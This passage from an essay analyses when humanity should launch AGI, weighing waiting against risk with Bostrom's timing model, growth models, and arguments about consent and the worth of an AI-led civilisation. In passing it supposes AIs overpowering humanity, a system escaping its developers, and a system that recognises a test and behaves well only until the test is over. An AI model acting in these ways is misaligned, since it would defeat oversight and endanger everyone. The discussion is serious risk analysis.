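In the first case, waiting 30 years raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 96%. In the last, other dangers are so great and safety improves so slowly that people should launch at once, despite a 20% chance that the launch ends in catastrophe. If the risk from other dangers never falls to zero, launching eventually is always right, because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe certain in the end.

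The model assumes that somebody can choose the launch date for everyone, that research keeps making AGI safer during the wait, and that a failed AGI destroys everything of value. It probably understates how impatient real decision-makers would be. A government that fears invasion will count its own destruction as a catastrophe, and might put the yearly background risk at 1% when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. If AGI risk shrinks by 10% a year, that government would launch at a risk of 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

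### Is faster progress safer?

Some economists think slowing technology down is the dangerous option. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world is passing through a dangerous stage, for instance because people can engineer viruses but can't yet stop them, faster progress shortens that stage. Stopping progress would keep the yearly risk at its current level forever.

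The simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a reason by adding a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A poor society has urgent uses for its money. In a rich society, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and protecting those lives is worth more, so the government spends more on safety. In their model, risk first rises with technology and then falls, much as air pollution has done in many countries.

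In their numerical example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and rising by 2% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead cuts out ten years of risk,

$$\int_0^{10} 0.001\,e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx 0.011,$$

which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 of a percentage point. That is close to the 0.8 points that the ten-year wait cost in the earlier example, as one would expect from the similar background risk.

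This is a strong argument against halting all technology permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying AGI. The leap in the example brings forward every technology together, vaccines as well as viruses, whereas a law could delay large AI models and leave vaccine research alone. Much of the danger from AGI also seems to come from introducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and their 2025 slides give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They find that with this kind of risk, faster progress may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it the same. If building AGI is equally risky whenever people do it, they can avoid the risk only by never building it, and a delay doesn't help. A delay helps if people learn something in the meantime that makes the launch safer.

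The latest version of their paper, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate which minimises existential risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their result that rich societies choose safety also depends on good policy. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the model has a single decision-maker for the whole world, so it leaves out rivalry. Two rich countries that fear each other may both keep building dangerous weapons, even if they have little need for extra consumption. His objection applies especially to AGI, because governments and companies already treat its development as a race.

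Ord found a different gap in the case for faster progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, he asks what would happen if science, wealth, institutions and moral attitudes all moved a year ahead of schedule. The answer depends on whether the date of humanity's eventual end moves too. Because life has tended to get better, one might expect every later year to be better than it would have been, but that expectation doesn't account for the end date.

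Suppose we advance progress by a year. If something outside our control, such as the sun burning out, fixes the date of humanity's end, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final, much higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, for example by leading to a weapon that destroys everyone soon after its invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity skips a year at today's quality and gains nothing. If a year is worth 1 unit now and would be worth 100 at the end, advancing progress gains 99 units in the first case and loses 1 in the second. Historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives doesn't help us decide which case we are in.

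Delaying all progress by a year reverses these results, so it costs 99 units if the date is fixed and gains 1 if the date moves. Either amount is trivial compared with the value of a future lasting a billion years. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, where a shift of one or ten years is barely visible. Delaying AGI could matter enormously to future generations only by changing which curve the future follows, for instance by preventing a catastrophe.

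### Would a civilisation of AIs be worth as much as ours?

Some critics of delay reject the assumption, used so far, that a catastrophe caused by AGI would mean the loss of everything. They argue that the usual case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life on Earth would leave no civilisation here, but AIs that killed or overpowered humanity would still exist and might settle the galaxies themselves. An impartial utilitarian cares how much well-being the future contains, whoever has it. So a utilitarian argument for delay needs the further premise that a future run by AIs would be much worse than one run by humans.

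The critics accept that somebody could defend this premise, but complain that people who favour delay rarely try. They suspect that it rests on a preference for the human species. That would be speciesism, the fault Peter Singer finds in people who give an animal's pain less weight merely because the animal isn't human. The critics agree that being killed by AIs would be terrible for people now alive. But those people would normally die and leave the world to strangers anyway, and the critics see no obvious reason why the strangers have to be human.

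In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts a disaster as existential if it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what such life could achieve. AIs that replaced us would also be intelligent life that began on Earth, so we need a further argument to show that most of the future's value would be lost if they drove humans extinct.

How much the gap matters depends on $w$, the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human-led one. In Bostrom's arithmetic, reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth $10(1-w)$ million years of delay. If an AI civilisation would be 90% as good as ours, that reduction is still worth a million years. But background risk makes the comparison much closer, because a pandemic that killed everyone before AGI existed would leave no AIs to carry on. The table shows the ten-year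 delay again, with a 0.1% yearly background risk and a 20% risk from AGI today.

| Value of an AI civilisation compared with a human-led one ($w$) | For the delay to pay, AGI risk must fall below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 10.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% |
| 1 | No reduction is enough |

The critics' argument therefore makes little difference unless an AI civilisation would be very nearly as good as ours. If it would be that good, the argument is decisive, at least for a utilitarian who considers only the far future. Defenders of delay have several replies.

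One objection is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being, however impressive its engineering. Many people who worry about AI risk can't claim that machines could never be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. But that view implies only that a machine doing the right computations would be conscious, and an AI might be able to run a galaxy without doing them. Those who reject the objection can also appeal to the kind of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences, since advanced AIs will probably have complex goals. Whether a goal matters morally if its owner feels nothing is an open question. A thermostat has a goal of a sort, and nobody thinks we have a duty to satisfy it.

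Another reply grants that the AIs would be conscious but denies that they would create much of value. They might devote the galaxies to something pointless, like Bostrom's imaginary AI that cares only about counting grains of sand. They might also be cruel and create vast numbers of lesser minds that suffer. In that case $w$ would be negative, and preventing a takeover would be worth more than Bostrom's arithmetic suggests. The critics answer that the AIs' values may not be alien, since developers train them on human writing, and that humans are hardly utilitarians themselves. Factory farming supports the second point. Still, these AIs would have killed or overpowered billions of people, which is some evidence that they care little for the welfare of others.

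The critics also say that we should suspend judgement about which future is better, because an AI civilisation might be far better than ours or far worse. But being unable to rank the two futures doesn't show that they are equally valuable. If all we can say is that $w$ lies between 0.2 and 1.5, then preventing a one-percentage-point risk of takeover is worth anything from 8 million years of delay to minus 5 million. On the imprecise view of probability, a utilitarian then can't rank delay against haste, so this uncertainty doesn't support haste.

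We know that humans are conscious, and that some of them have persuaded their societies to abandon practices such as slavery. We have no comparable evidence about AIs that have taken over a world. This is a reason to estimate $w$ below 1, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

The last reply is that the case for delay isn't purely utilitarian and that this is not a fault. People value many things besides total well-being, including their languages, their families' futures and projects they hope others will continue. They may also think they owe something to the people who left them the world and to those who expect to inherit it. On this view, "better" has to mean better by the standards of whoever is judging, and humans have only human standards. Children usually share much of what their parents care about, because they inherit their parents' genes and grow up in their culture. An AI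 might share very little of it, so being replaced by AIs would be a greater loss than being succeeded by our grandchildren.

The critics compare this to a nationalism that puts the nation above its people. They offer a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone now alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely different set of humans replaces them. The critics expect most people to choose the first, even though it ends the human species.

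They are probably right about what people would choose. But the first future is also far better for everyone alive today, so the choice shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. A fairer test would be to ask people whether they would rather have humans or aliens come after them if their own lives were equally good in both futures. Many would choose humans, and some of them would be speciesist. Others would choose humans because they expect humans to continue things worth continuing, and would be just as happy with digital successors who did the same. Their preference isn't speciesist, because it depends on what the successors care about.

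Someone who supports delay for these reasons can't use Bostrom's figures, which apply only to a view that adds up well-being over time. They have to decide how much humanity's survival matters to them compared with the years of better health that people now alive might lose through a delay, and ask whether those people would agree to wait. One version of Bostrom's later model of the timing of superintelligence counts those years of better health.

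## What would delay cost or gain for people now alive?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. These deaths hardly affect the calculation of whether to delay AGI when weighed against a future that could last a billion years, but they are the main loss from waiting on a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who puts the revolver down is safe. A patient with advanced coronary disease might die on the operating table, but if he refuses surgery, he faces a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day. If the surgery works, he gains years of healthier life. Ageing puts everyone in roughly this patient's position, so Bostrom answers Yudkowsky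 and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

A failed launch of superintelligence, however, could kill everyone, whereas a patient's death in surgery leaves other people alive. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations to see what would be best for people now alive.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 years of life left on average without AGI and would have 1,400 with it. If launching AGI now has a chance $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

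$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years is how long people could expect to live if medicine kept everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If AGI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

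Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The comparison allows only two options, launching now or never, and leaves out launching later and more safely. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### How long to wait

Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before AGI and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. If both rates are constant, average remaining life is $1/m_0$ years before and $1/m_1$ years after, so averages of 40 and 1,400 years give $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$. Let $a$ be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that $a$ falls at a continuous rate $k$ because of safety research.

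Launching now gives each person $(1-a)/m_1$ expected years. If people wait a short time $dt$ instead, they gain $dt$ years of ordinary life, and the risk falls by $ka\,dt$, which is worth $ka\,dt/m_1$ years. But each person has a chance $m_0\,dt$ of dying before the launch and losing those $(1-a)/m_1$ years. Waiting is therefore better as long as

$$1 + \frac{ka}{m_1} > \frac{m_0(1-a)}{m_1}.$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and collecting the terms in $a$ shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

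$$a^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0}.$$

Bostrom gets the same result in his Appendix A by maximising expected years of life. If the risk starts at $a_0$, the best wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{a_0(k+m_0)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to an AGI that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

| Rate at which the risk falls ($k$) | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Best wait |
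|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. When progress is slow, a year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die of ordinary causes that year, so waiting isn't worthwhile. When progress is fast, waiting is worthwhile only until research has removed most of the risk, which doesn't take long. If the risk starts at 50%, the longest wait at any rate of progress is just under ten years, when $k$ is about 0.08. If it starts at 80%, the longest wait is about twenty years.

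*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states progress as a yearly percentage, so its 10% a year corresponds to a $k$ of 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years. One entry in its main table seems to be a mistake. The table gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

The previous section's rule for future generations was almost the same, but used the yearly risk of existential catastrophe instead of the yearly death rate. With a background risk of 0.1%, an AGI risk of 20% and $k = 0.1$, the best wait under that rule was 30 years, by which time the AGI risk had fallen to 1%. With $m_0$ at 2.5%, the best wait for people now alive is less than four months, with a launch risk of 19%.

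Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who value only their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. The formula for $a^*$ shows how this could happen, because it doesn't contain the starting risk. Suppose a selfish developer faces a 50% risk and is waiting for it to reach 19%. If someone gives him a technique that cuts the risk to 19% today, he launches today, nine years sooner but no more safely than he would have without it.

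### Whose death rate?

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year, but the actual number is 62 million, or about 0.8%. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it does so by spreading deaths evenly over time. Most people now alive will die in old age, which for most of them is decades away.

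The result derived above depends heavily on the death rate around the time of launch. At a rate of 0.8%, with $k = 0.1$ and a starting risk of 50%, people should launch when the risk reaches 7%, after about 20 years. The death rate will rise as people now alive grow older, so the best wait is somewhat less than 20 years but still well over nine.

The same formula shows how far people's interests diverge.

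| Yearly death rate | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Best wait from a 50% risk ($k = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the whole world today) | 7% | 20 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average) | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 5% (roughly a person of 80 in a rich country) | 33% | 4 years |
| 50% (someone gravely ill) | 83% | None |

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a successful AGI would give everyone, so for her $m_0$ equals $m_1$ and $a^*$ is zero. Under this rule, she should wait as long as research is still reducing the risk, at least until her death rate starts to rise with age. The 80-year-old woman from the start of this discussion might reasonably want a launch within a few years. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure.

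Counting only people now alive also makes the answer depend on when the calculation is done, because a child born next year will count in next year's calculation but not in today's. New children keep the average death rate low, so a government that repeated the calculation every year would keep concluding that it should launch at a lower risk than it had planned.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

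The calculations so far give every year of life equal weight, however distant. Bostrom also considers people who value later years less simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 more years is worth about 18 years of life today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. A successful launch would then give people less than twice as much value as they already have. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

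He then supposes that life after AGI would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for caution by assuming that the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling that length for the rest of a person's life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so she would refuse a coin flip between doubling it and dying, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were below 40%.

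These are some of the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
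| Life after AGI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Caution about losing what one has | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

If safety improves by 10% a year, no other assumption changes the model's recommended wait by more than a few years, but at 1% a year the wait can be anything from nothing to most of a century, depending on how people feel about the distant future. Any best launch date from this model therefore depends on a guess about the speed of safety research, which nobody knows how to measure.

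A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait people prefer, depending on how good life after AGI would be. If it is no better than life now, impatient people prefer to wait longer, because they have less to gain from the extra centuries. If it is twice as good, they want it sooner. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years in the first case and shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years in the second.

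The prospect of better lives after AGI shortens the justified delay, but only up to a limit, because people have to survive to enjoy them. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life justifies an immediate launch only if the risk is already below about 34%.

Even under the cautious version, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still very high. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time is when it reaches 20.6%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best time is when it reaches 47.9%. These results depend heavily on that power of 0.74, and what people say about ordinary lifespans is weak evidence of how they would value living to 900.

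### If AGI brought wealth instead of long life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should take for the sake of growth. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones has a planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of human extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

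A simple example shows why. Suppose the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk but keeps the gains. Let $c$ be consumption as a multiple of today's, and $u(c)$ the value of a year lived at that level. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile while

$$0.10\,c\,u'(c) > 0.01\,u(c).$$

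The planner weighs the benefit of more growth against the expected loss from extinction. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, and let $c$ be consumption as a multiple of today's level. If every 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, then $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, with a 33% chance that everyone dies during that time. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$, the planner stops after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

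In Jones's model, the planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. As people grow richer, each further gain in wealth is worth less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. Longer life doesn't lose value in this way, because it gives people more years, which are what extinction would take from them. The case for a risky early launch therefore depends mostly on medicine. A government that expected AGI to make its citizens rich but no healthier should be much more cautious than Bostrom's results suggest.

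### Priority to people who are worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and people who are dying won't live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. He gives no figures for this effect.

He considers several ways age might make a person better or worse off. One is that old people are better off because they have already had more life. Against this, he imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just because the child has lived less so far.

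Another possibility is that years beyond about seventy add little to the value of a life. If so, the old have little to gain from AGI, while the young could lose the decades they would normally have had, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that old age seems a poor time to be alive mainly because it now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but the patients were considering only the next year, not a life extended by a thousand years.

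The argument from priority also assumes that poor people would receive the new medicine. If the rich got centuries of extra life while the poor shared only the risk, concern for the worse off would favour waiting, at least until somebody had settled who would get the medicine.

### A pause once AGI exists

In the basic model, safety research is equally productive at all times, but Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once researchers had the AGI itself to study. He therefore separates the years before AGI exists from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely.

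In his main scenarios, research during such a pause cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months. At the 5% rate, the following five years remove only about a quarter of what is left.

The best pauses are therefore usually short. If AGI is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is 3.6 months. If a launch today would carry any risk from 50% to 99%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

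If people could also bring AGI forward, many of these scenarios favour doing so. Suppose AGI is due in five years, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch is then about 26%, compared with about 20% if people had kept to the original date and paused for the same time. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

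The advice to hurry depends on Bostrom's assumed rates of progress and on someone being able to hold back a finished AGI. If the system can escape from its developers, or a rival is about to deploy its own, people may speed towards AGI and then find that they can't pause. Bostrom himself lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire.

A pause also gives people time to run tests. Bostrom models a simple test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, AGI already exists, its risk is unknown, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year for five years after the first 16 months. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year in those five years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing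 is worthwhile in both cases because the decision-maker can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These gains would disappear if a system could recognise a test and behave well only until it was over.

### Would AGI bring long life?

A long wait between the launch of a superintelligence and a cure for ageing would hardly change the model's results. The superintelligence might design a cure within a month, but doctors would still have to test it, and factories would have to make enough for billions of people. If the cure became available 20 years after the launch, and people kept dying at 2.5% a year until then, a successful launch would still give people now alive about 865 more years on average. The risk at which they should launch would fall only from 19.4% to 19.1%, because a year's delay to AGI would still delay the cure by a year. But the cure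 would probably come too late for the woman of eighty, so her interests would no longer be much of a reason to hurry.

Whether AGI could extend life so far at all matters much more. If AGI only raised the average from 40 years to 60, people facing a 50% risk with $k = 0.1$ should wait 20 years instead of 9.5. A sceptic might give a 90% chance that a successful AGI would not extend life and a 10% chance that it would bring the full 1,400 years. The next table shows the highest risk worth accepting in a choice between launching now and never launching, if AGI doesn't improve life in other ways.

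| Chance that a successful AGI brings 1,400-year lives | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |

Doubt about the medicine alone makes a modest difference, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is still worth 140 years on average. Combined with ordinary impatience, it reduces the acceptable risk from 97% to 7%. Bostrom reports that no single change to his basic model overturns the result, but several reasonable changes together can.

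People might also get some of the medicine without AGI. If ordinary research or more limited AI systems reduced the death rate, people would lose less by waiting. If they reduced it all the way to $m_1$, then $a^*$ would be zero, and people who didn't discount the future should wait as long as safety was improving.

Bostrom accepts this. He says that if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. He also models a fall to $m_1$ as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If that fall happened today, with a 3% discount rate and the slower of his two schedules for safety research during a pause, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50% risk, and from 6.3 to 18 years for an 80% risk. With a 1.5% discount rate, these pauses would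 be about 15 and 34 years.

Bostrom thinks that breakthroughs in longevity medicine are unlikely to come quickly from AI that falls just short of AGI, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to spread. Critics object that he never estimates the likelihood of such breakthroughs, although he sets out eight detailed scenarios for the pace of safety research. In reply, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for living people, but said that it has been slow so far. He added that if AI short of superintelligence does speed it up, that is another reason to pause late rather than early.

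### Is a risk to everyone just a sum of risks to each person?

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom says that the risk in his formulas can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under his arithmetic, a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as one that is certain to kill 30% of people, chosen at random, if survivors get very long lives in both cases.

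Critics use this as an argument against the whole approach. Almost everyone would call the second launch mass murder, and the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about what comes after, because it might leave nobody to rebuild or have children. The critics therefore doubt that the first launch could be wise.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also pointed out that some people care about inequality in how lives turn out, not only in people's chances. The first launch treats everyone alike, whereas the second creates winners and victims, which may explain part of our horror at the second. But few people would want a disaster to kill the survivors too for the sake of equality. The later models also still support launching at risks of 20% or more, so the critics' argument applies to them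 as well.

The formulas also treat death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch instead left people under a cruel machine or ruler, the same life-extending technology could prolong their suffering for centuries. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to about 49%.

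### What people want for their children and for humanity

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculations cover only how long and how well people live, when most people also want other things. He thinks an average person, if asked, wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that the paper doesn't cover whether people consent to the risk.

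He is right that an immediate launch is sometimes best in the model at a risk of 95%, but this happens only if safety research achieves nothing. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the same table gives a wait of 15.5 years.

Bostrom expects people's wishes on behalf of their relatives to roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. That may be true of relatives who are already alive. But a couple who hope to have a child in ten years have a reason to want a safer launch, and nobody has a matching wish for an earlier launch for that child's sake, since an unborn child can't die of old age during the delay.

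Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis has no place for this concern. He calls Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say that it isn't his recommendation.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his complete moral theory, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments are closer to this view than to longtermism, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. They are right, and even a little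 concern for whether future people exist can change the best date considerably.

If the risk is again 50%, with $k = 0.1$ and a death rate of 2.5%, launching at once would give people now alive about 700 more years on average. The best wait for them, 9.5 years, would give them about 900, with a 19% chance that the launch kills everyone. Waiting 20 years instead would give them about 807 and lower that chance to 7%, so they could cut the risk to humanity by almost two-thirds by giving up a tenth of their expected years.

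At the world's actual death rate of 0.8%, the sacrifice would be even smaller, because a wait of about 20 years is already close to the best one for people now alive. The best wait for future generations would still be longer, at about 39 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year. By then, the AGI risk would have fallen to 1%. At Bostrom's death rate, people now alive would lose about 40% of the years they could otherwise expect by waiting that long.

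## Who may impose the risk of AGI, or the cost of waiting?

Forcing a gamble on people can be wrong even when the odds are good for all of them. If a bank manager secretly bets your savings on a horse, he wrongs you even if the horse wins. Calculations of expected years of life leave out this kind of wrong because they treat humanity as one person deciding for himself.

Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. When the driver asks whether he should try it, you say no.

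Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Both had to weigh a benefit against a small chance of disaster, but Altman's choice differed in three ways. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe. Far more was at stake, since the model might do a great deal of good but might, at worst, kill eight billion people. And Altman had asked almost none of the people he might be putting at risk, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

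He seems right about the missing estimate and the missing permission, but the larger stakes could count for or against taking the risk. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death takes away about 146 days of expected life, which is 42,000 times as long as the five minutes saved. A successful superintelligence that brought 1,400 years of life would make the same risk far more worthwhile. GPT-5 offered no such benefit, so the taxi comparison suits it well. The comparison is still useful against someone who wants to launch a superintelligence that could cure ageing, but mainly because the driver asks the passenger's permission first.

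OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without causing a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, just as landing the jump wouldn't show that the driver had been careful. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable" in a report dated 1946.

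### Consent and its substitutes

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would probably save his life, even for reasons the surgeon thinks foolish. Humanity has not consented to the launch of superintelligence. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds it. He considers it paternalistic to go ahead without that agreement on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests.

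Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated wishes may differ from the interests he calculates. Better information could change some of their beliefs about how risky AGI is, but caring about their grandchildren isn't a mistake that experts should correct.

The surgery analogy has another weakness, which is awkward for people who want to wait. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop other patients from having it, but a decision about AGI applies to everyone. Häggström draws on work by the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson, Jukka Varelius and Pak-Hang Wong on whether informed consent can extend from medicine to large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can build anything that affects many people. Without a veto, some people will bear risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it is then inappropriate to speak of informed consent.

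If everyone may veto the risks imposed on them, they may veto waiting as well as launching AGI. A dying woman who hopes that AGI will save her hasn't agreed to a ten-year delay. If launching and waiting both need everyone's consent, neither is allowed, yet one of them has to happen. Anyone who demands consent only for the launch must explain why waiting doesn't need it.

Many people feel that moral reasoning doesn't stop at AGI. Pointer (2026) mentions in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It would be odd to say that OpenAI needed the public's permission to hold back its own product.

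One substitute for actual consent is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk death every day for smaller pleasures. Häggström believes that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk. Neither offers evidence, and they may be imagining different bargains, since Decker doesn't say how large a risk people would take.

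Even a correct guess about what people would agree to might not be enough. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious. If he is awake, they have to ask him, however sure they are of his answer. People alive today can answer, so a developer who relies on a guess about what they would say is like a surgeon who doesn't ask because the patient might refuse.

Häggström instead proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He says no country has held such an election. Majorities already approve risks for everyone when they vote for new motorways or power stations. They can't normally vote to endanger a minority for their own profit. This objection to a vote on AGI is weaker if the voters run the same risk, but stronger if one country votes to build it, because people elsewhere would share the danger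 without a vote.

### Is waiting a way of harming people?

Most people think that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help them. It is worse to push a man into a river, where he drowns, than to walk past a drowning man without throwing him a rope. On this view, a company that kills people by launching a dangerous system has harmed them, while a company that decides not to build AGI has only failed to save people from diseases it didn't cause.

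This distinction can change the acceptable risk a great deal. Take again the choice between launching now and never launching, with 40 years of remaining life without AGI and 1,400 with it. A successful launch adds 1,360 years, and a failed one takes away 40. If the years that a launch takes away count $\lambda$ times as much as the years it adds, launching with risk $x$ is acceptable only if

$$1360(1-x) > 40\lambda x, \quad\text{or}\quad x < \frac{34}{34+\lambda}.$$

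With $\lambda = 1$, this gives the familiar limit of about 97%. The limit falls to 77% if harm counts ten times as much, 25% if a hundred times, and 3% if a thousand times. So even someone who thinks killing is a hundred times worse than failing to save could accept a very dangerous launch if they believed it would bring long life.

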